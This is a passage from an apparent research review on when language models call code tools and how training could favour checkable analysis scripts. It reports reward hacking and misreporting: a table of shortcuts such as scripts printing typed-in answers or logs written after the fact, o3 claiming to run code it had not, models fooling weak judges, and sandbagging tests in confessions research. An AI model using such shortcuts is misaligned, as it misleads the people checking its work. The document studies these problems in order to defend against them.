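Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the models. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* gave a set of school-level word problems to 16 models, including several leading ones from late 2025. It classed a problem as simple for a given model if that model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts, and as complex otherwise.

| Model | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without and with tools | Accuracy on complex problems, without and with tools |
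| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3%, 95.0% | 11.2%, 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0%, 86.5% | 11.9%, 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 71.0%, 72.8% | 23.4%, 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3%, 94.2% | 9.0%, 20.1% |

On simple problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 called tools about ten times as often as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 called them only about once in every five complex problems, which was twice its rate on simple ones. Gemini 3 Pro called tools at nearly the same rate on both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called them less often on complex problems than on simple ones.

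The researchers conclude that needless tool calls reduce accuracy on simple problems. But they seem to have used the same eight attempts to decide which problems were simple and to score the models without tools. A problem that a model solves about half the time counts as simple if those attempts go well, and the model will tend to score lower on it in any new set of attempts. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while averaging one call per ten simple problems, so something other than the calls probably caused much of its loss.

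Models' choices also vary by task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) measured the need for a tool separately for each model. In 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic cases, the models either called a tool they didn't need or skipped one they needed. Qwen3-8B made an unneeded call in 38.2% of arithmetic cases, but on a test of common misconceptions it more often skipped a call it needed. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that a model's estimate of whether it needs help doesn't reliably predict whether it calls a tool.

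The way the prompt presents a tool also affects which route a model chooses. Each When2Tool environment offers tools made for exactly the kind of question being asked, so calling one is an obvious choice, whereas a general Python interpreter requires the model to think of a program first. Su and colleagues found that merely renaming a tool from "search" to "google_search_tool" broke calls by Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained on one fixed format.

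The definition of an "unnecessary" tool call may matter most. Under the 50% rule, a call is unnecessary even if the model gets the problem wrong three times in eight without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 29% of its "simple" answers wrong without tools, so many of its calls on those problems may have been worth making. When2Tool bases its labels on whether the model succeeded without tools, and it counts a lucky guess as a success.

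These definitions also don't account for whether someone has to check the answer. A benchmark might count the program for the trial's mean difference as tool overuse, but a statistician who has to approve the result of −6.3 would still want the program if it contains the calculation. The three-line program with typed-in averages takes about as much work to write and gives the statistician almost nothing to check.

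### What a user can do through instructions

Users can change how often a model runs code more easily than they can get it to choose well when to run it. On When2Tool's chained questions, telling models that tool use was mandatory raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 62.4% to 77.8%. Four other models gained between half a percentage point and eight points, and Qwen3-4B lost six points.

The 2024 models always wrote code when given the instruction "Use code to answer the following question", according to Chen and colleagues, but the code wasn't always useful. Without an interpreter to give it feedback, GPT-4o solved 5% of the Game of 24 problems when it had to write code and 23% when it had to answer in words. Many of its programs checked only a few combinations the model had picked, instead of searching all of them. With an interpreter, the same instruction raised its score from 18% to 63%.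 Across all the tasks, the instruction helped GPT-4o slightly and made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 slightly to moderately worse.

An instruction should therefore describe what the program has to do. For the trial, a user could write:

> Before you state any result, write a program that loads trial.csv and calculates it. Don't type in values you worked out yourself. Print the result and the number of patients it is based on, and report only what the program printed.

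When someone else has to check the work, it is also better not to ask a model to use tools sparingly, because the model may then skip tool calls that the reviewer needs.

None of these studies tested this wording, and agents sometimes claim to have followed instructions when they haven't, so it is worth opening the program to find the line that loads the data. Another quick test is to rename trial.csv, which also exposes a script that invents patients. A program that calculates the difference from the file will stop with an error, while the one with typed-in averages will still print −6.3.

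## How models could be trained to prefer checkable work

Instructions can change how often a model runs code, but its default behavior comes from training. Most published training methods reward only a correct final answer, so a model gets no extra reward for leaving work that someone else can check.

### Examples first, then rewards

Developers usually teach a model to use a code interpreter in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions that contain text, programs and the programs' outputs. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues describe a version in which the model learns to imitate the text and programs but not the outputs, so it isn't trained to predict what a program will print.

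The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In *ReTool* (2025), the model can run code during each attempt, and the score depends only on whether the final answer is right (an outcome reward).

A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares several attempts at the same problem:

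advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model answers the question about the trial's mean difference eight times and gets it right six times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If the model calculated −6.3 from trial.csv in one right attempt and guessed it in another, both attempts get +0.58.

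### What a penalty per tool call does

An outcome reward still favours code on questions where code is more often right. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* expresses this as a rule. A model that maximises its reward should call a tool only if

gain in the chance of a right answer > cost of the call / reward for a right answer

If tool calls carry no penalty, even a small gain is enough to favor making them. This may explain why outcome rewards increased tool use in the researchers' training runs, from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem for Qwen2.5-7B. But more calls don't necessarily make more of the work checkable. For example, a program that subtracts two typed-in averages earns the same reward as one that calculates those averages from the file.

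The researchers then continued training and penalized right answers by 0.05 per call. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Outcome reward: accuracy | Outcome reward: calls | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
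| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 94.1% | 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% | 3.2 | 59.2% | 1.5 |

The penalty saved a lot of computation with little loss of accuracy. In the first row, though, the smaller model's answers became harder for a person to check. At least seven in ten now come without a program, and the model still gets about one word problem in 13 wrong.

A penalty can even give the less accurate route a higher score. In this scheme, a wrong answer scores −1 and a right one scores 1 minus the penalties. Suppose an agent answers the blood-pressure question with two calls, one to inspect the file and one to run the program, and is right 98% of the time. The penalties total 0.10, so its average score is 0.98 × 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.86. If it answers directly and is right 94% of the time, its average is 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. Training would push the model towards answering directly,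 which produces three times as many mistakes and leaves no program to rerun.

### A small model that steers a larger one

*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to direct GPT-4o to answer each question in code or in words. The Llama model then either accepts each answer or has GPT-4o try again, for up to five rounds.

The training data came from 28 kinds of puzzle and calculation, such as sudoku and the Game of 24. For fine-tuning, GPT-4o played both roles, and the researchers kept 12,000 conversations that ended in a right answer. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of options to make the better one more likely. A right answer in round i scored 15 − i and a wrong one scored −i, so the guide learned to reach right answers in fewer rounds.

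Under that scoring, the guide would do better on a problem it couldn't solve by giving up in round 2, for −2, than by trying until round 5, for −5. To prevent this, the researchers used only pairs in which at least one option had a positive score, which left 5,500 pairs.

With the guide, GPT-4o's average score on 37 tasks rose from 53.3 to 86.4, where 100 would mean matching the best method on every task. On the nine tasks absent from the training data, it rose from 34.5 to 81.3. Newer models, however, need less guidance on such puzzles.

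GPT-4o often wrote programs that merely printed an answer the model had already worked out in words. Chen and colleagues therefore added a simple script that looked for loops, searches and other signs of real calculation, and reported its findings to the guide. Without that script, the average score was 77.3. The researchers used it to improve accuracy, but the same idea could also help people who check an agent's work detect programs that calculate nothing.

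### Removing the prose between programs

Models often do arithmetic in the prose between two programs and then copy the result into the next program. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) removed that prose in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*. Their method, THINC, lets the model write one opening plan in words, and then only programs until it gives its answer.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote the example solutions. The researchers kept 12,200 that reached the right answer, ran without errors, contained at least three programs and used less than half their length for the plan. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on these examples, then trained them further using GRPO, with an outcome reward and eight attempts per problem.

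| Model with 4 billion parameters | Average on five sets of competition problems |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, words only | 65.0% |
| Original model with Python | 62.6% |
| THINC after fine-tuning | 48.1% |
| THINC after reinforcement learning | 78.1% |
| ASTER, which allows prose between programs | 73.8% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the format but lowered its accuracy, and reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. ASTER is the fairest comparison for THINC because both started from the same original model. THINC scored higher than ASTER on all five sets and made about half as many tool calls, but its lead was small on some sets, and the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap.

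In 99.2% of THINC's attempts, the final answer appeared in the output of one of its programs, compared with 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent.

In one example, the model had to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. In its plan, it rewrote the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. Its first program tried the possible pairs and found 70 values. Later programs counted them again by another method and listed the 30 numbers that can't be written this way. Unlike the lottery program, which only repeated a formula, these programs could have exposed a mistake in the reasoning.

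The 99.2% is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program can print a number it didn't calculate. THINC's format requires some copying because each program starts with an empty memory. The larger model was therefore told to type values from earlier outputs into the example solutions, and a reviewer has to check those values against the outputs. The model also still does some of its reasoning in words, in comments inside the programs.

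### A recipe with no reward for tool calls

Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3's Thinking models almost never used Python when offered it, and developed a full training recipe to change this. For fine-tuning, they chose problems that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved much more often with tools than without. The larger model's solutions served as examples of when code was worth using. In a smaller test, accuracy on one competition set was 75.0% when training problems were chosen this way and 69.6% when they were chosen at random.

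Training only on solutions with tools reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy without an interpreter from 54.3% to 34.1% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The model kept writing programs that nothing could run, made up their outputs, and reasoned from those. In one case, it repeated nearly the same line more than 1,500 times until it ran out of space. The same effect may help explain why o3 told users that it had run Python when it had no interpreter. Adding solutions written entirely in words brought the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy back to 49.0%.

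The reinforcement learning stage used 4,325 very hard problems, each in one version with tools and one without. The researchers gave no reward for calling a tool, because the reward's weight would be hard to set and the model might learn to make pointless calls. They relied instead on the problems being too hard to solve in words. After training, the smaller model solved 71.3% of BeyondAIME with Python and 58.5% without it. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 82.5% with Python and 71.0% without it.

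The recipe works well for accuracy, but the resulting work is awkward to review. Cheng and colleagues compared two larger models as sources of training examples. One wrote many short pieces of code that relied on variables from earlier pieces, and the other wrote longer, self-contained programs. A student model trained on the short pieces was more accurate and wrote shorter responses, so the researchers chose that style. That student made about 29 calls per problem, compared with 1.2 for a student trained on the longer programs. A reviewer would rather rerun one complete script than 29 fragments that work only in the right order, so an agent trained this way should write a clean final script once it has an answer.

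All three teams trained their models on mathematics or puzzles with a single right answer. Cheng and colleagues also tested theirs on science questions, where the larger model scored 53.0% on *FrontierScience*, up from 44.9% for the original model without tools. But none of these tests gave a model an ambiguous question about a file with blank cells, like trial.csv. The results show that training can change how much a model relies on code, but not that the trained model would analyse such a file better.

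### A reward for checkable answers

A developer could reward checkable work directly. This formula is an illustration, with invented weights:

reward = C + 0.2 × T + 0.2 × S − 0.01 × K

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. T is the share of reported numbers that trace to saved output. S is 1 if the saved script gives the same numbers when the training software reruns it in an empty folder with only the raw data. K is the cost of the work in cents.

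Suppose one agent reads all of trial.csv and replies "−6.3 mmHg", while another writes the longer script, saves its results and reports the same figure. This example uses the earlier cost estimates for Claude Opus 5.5.

| | Direct answer | Answer with a script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer (C) | 1 | 1 |
| Traced numbers (T) | 0 | 1 |
| Clean rerun (S) | 0 | 1 |
| Cost in cents (K) | 5.8 | 3.0 |
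| **Illustrative reward** | **0.94** | **1.37** |
| Outcome reward only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Outcome reward with 0.05 off per call | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The weights of 0.2 are probably too large. A keyword search for "dizz" that answers 55% of questions about nurses' notes correctly and leaves a perfect record would receive an average reward of 0.95 before deductions. A model that reads the notes and is right 90% of the time but leaves no record would receive 0.90, so training would favour the search.

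Credits of 0.02 each would avoid this, and under GRPO they could still have a strong effect. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right and four of them come with a good script. Ignoring costs, those four score 1.04 and the others score 1.00. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.02 here, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If two of the four attempts without a script are wrong instead, the advantages become +0.61 for right answers with a script, +0.52 for right answers without one, and −1.73 for wrong answers. The credits therefore act as a tie-breaker and matter most when the model can already get the answer right.

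Current training methods often discard problems that the model always solves. Hwang and colleagues removed such problems because an outcome reward provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same score. A developer who wants checkable work should keep some of them.

Researchers have tried rewards similar to each part of the formula. *ARCHER* (2026) trains small models to use a calculator and gives most of its tool credit for staying consistent with the calculator's results. It also deducts a little credit for calls that the reference solution doesn't need. *Tool-R1* (2025) rewards the share of a model's code that runs without errors, which is a much weaker test than rerunning a finished script from the raw data. *ToRL* (2025) describes a deduction of 0.5 for code that doesn't run, but leaves it out of the main experiments. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tests the cost term. None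 of these papers tests the whole formula, or any part of it on scientific data analysis.

### How a model could game the reward

Reinforcement learning finds whatever earns the reward, including shortcuts that the developer didn't intend.

| Shortcut | Why it earns credit | Possible reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The script loads trial.csv, draws a chart and then prints a typed-in −6.3 | It runs cleanly and the number is in its output | Rerun it on altered data |
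| The agent writes a log after choosing its answer | The number traces to a file | Accept only logs that the training software recorded |
| The script reads its answer from an old results file | A rerun in the same folder gives the same number | Rerun it in an empty folder with only the raw data |
| The script prints thousands of numbers | Almost any reported number will match one of them | Require a short results file with named values |
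| The report leaves out numbers that are hard to trace | The share of traced numbers goes up | List the required numbers in the task |

The most useful reply is to rerun the script on altered data, because this tests whether the answer depends on the file. For example, the training software could add 10 mmHg to each patient's second reading in the drug group. A correct script's answer would rise by exactly 10, from −6.3 to 3.7, but a script with the answer typed in would still print −6.3.

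The same test catches the honest mistake of filling blanks with zeros. A script that did this would have its answer move from −10.3 to −1.0, a change of 9.3 instead of 10, because 14 of the 200 patients on the drug have no reading to alter. But the test would miss a script that counts some patients twice, because its answer would still move by exactly 10. To catch that error, the software could add a second row for a few patients in doses.csv and check that the answer stays the same. The changes should vary from run to run so that the model can't learn to recognise them.

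These tests can't show whether the script answers the right question. The output of a script that compares only the second readings would also move by 10. Someone still has to supply a trusted answer for the correctness term, and for many research questions nobody has one.

Giving credit for good records only when the answer is right may backfire. *FaithEyes* (2026), which trains models to examine images with code, tested a reward for useful tool calls that depended on a right answer. Up to 18% of the code failed to run during training, and the model eventually stopped using tools. The result may not carry over to data analysis, but it is a reason to test giving credit both with and without that condition.

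*GRACE-DS* (2026) scores data science agents on their process as well as on the quality of their final result on hidden test data. The code part of the process score had an average correlation of only 0.05 with final quality, and the true correlation could easily be zero. When prompts told agents to maximise the process score, it rose by at most 0.014 and final quality fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Training could push agents to exploit this weakness much more than prompts did. Rewarding a process that looks good is therefore riskier than rewarding a script that passes tests on altered files.

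### Training for solutions that people can follow

Rewarding only right answers can also make a model's written solutions harder to follow. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tried to prevent this with a prover-verifier game on school-level mathematics. A strong model (the prover) wrote solutions, and a much weaker model (the verifier) learned to judge whether they were right. In some rounds the prover had to convince the verifier of a right answer, and in others it had to convince it of a wrong one. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when arguing for right answers. However, the prover was less accurate than it would have been if trained for right answers alone.

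The same idea could apply to analysis code. A weaker model, or a person with five minutes, would judge from the script whether −6.3 is right, and the agent would get a higher reward when they could tell. This would favour short scripts with clear names. The training would also need provers that hide mistakes on purpose, because otherwise the agent might learn to write code that only looks trustworthy.

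### Training models to admit shortcuts

Another approach is to ask the model what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut never lowers the reward for the main answer, so the model has less incentive to hide it.

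In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even though the counts were wrong, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model said that it had missed the required lengths.

OpenAI also deliberately trained a model against such a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge about its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this could happen in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the judge 50% of the time. The model then gets more reward on average by using the trick. A lie in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but an honest admission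 is easy to write and verify. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, the model gets more reward by confessing honestly than by lying.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

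Later results are encouraging but mixed. Barak and colleagues found that, after a newer training run, the model was much more likely to say in its confessions that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse. Most of the weaker confessions were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a high score. The researchers also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that looks for signs of particular influences on an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the answering model's written reasoning.

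For data analysis, confessions should help most with shortcuts the model knows it took. An agent might admit that it typed the two averages into its program, or wrote "verified" without running a check. Confessions would help much less with silent errors. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that fills blanks with zeros and thinks this is correct would have no reason to report it. A confession is also more text from the same model, so a reader should use it to decide which lines of the script to read first.

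### The case against a general preference for code

A model that learned to write code for everything would do worse on some questions. Chen and colleagues measured this by making GPT-4o use a single method for every task.

| Task | Words only | Code only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku | 0% | 100% |
| Multiplying numbers | 8% | 100% |
| Working out dates from a description | 88% | 72% |
| Putting items in order from a list of constraints | 84% | 60% |
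| Planning how to stack blocks | 52% | 32% |

Code scored higher on average, at 69.6 against 52.1 on a normalised scale. A small model trained to choose one route for each question scored 77.9. The code-only programs, like DeepSeek's on tables from scientific papers, had to be right the first time. That makes them more brittle than an agent's code, though even an agent can't repair a program whose rule doesn't fit the question.

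Questions that need judgement are the biggest concern. If training rewards programs for running cleanly, a model can earn the reward most easily by writing a search for "dizz", which reruns perfectly. To encourage the mixed route instead, the reward would have to use hand-labelled examples of such questions and accept saved judgements as valid records.

Writing a program for every question that comes up in conversation would also waste time and money, and models on the When2Tool benchmark already made needless tool calls.

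*AutoTIR* (2025) rewards a model for using a code interpreter on mathematics with heavy calculation and a search engine on difficult factual questions. Someone must decide in advance which tool suits each type of question, and they can misclassify a question. For example, "How many notes report dizziness?" looks like a counting question, but most of the difficulty is in reading the notes.

Training models to prefer code only when somebody will check the result seems more sensible than training a general preference for code. Each training task could state whether a number is for conversation or for a report that somebody will check, and a tested script could earn credit only in the second case. The model would then learn to respond to the reader's needs, which an outcome reward can't represent. None of the works described here has tested this.

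A laboratory may be able to get some of the benefit by giving the agent a better workspace, without waiting for a developer to change the training reward. *AdaPRA* (2026) gave a data-science agent a persistent workspace and command-line tools. On easier prediction tasks, the share of valid submissions rose from 76.3% to 100%, and the agent's average percentile from 44.5 to 60.8. Adding a supervising agent that could run its own checks, such as comparing the spread of the predictions with that of the real values, raised the percentile by another 8.2 points. On harder tasks, the workspace added 4.2 points and the supervisor 10.6. These tests measured prediction quality, not how easily a person could review the work.
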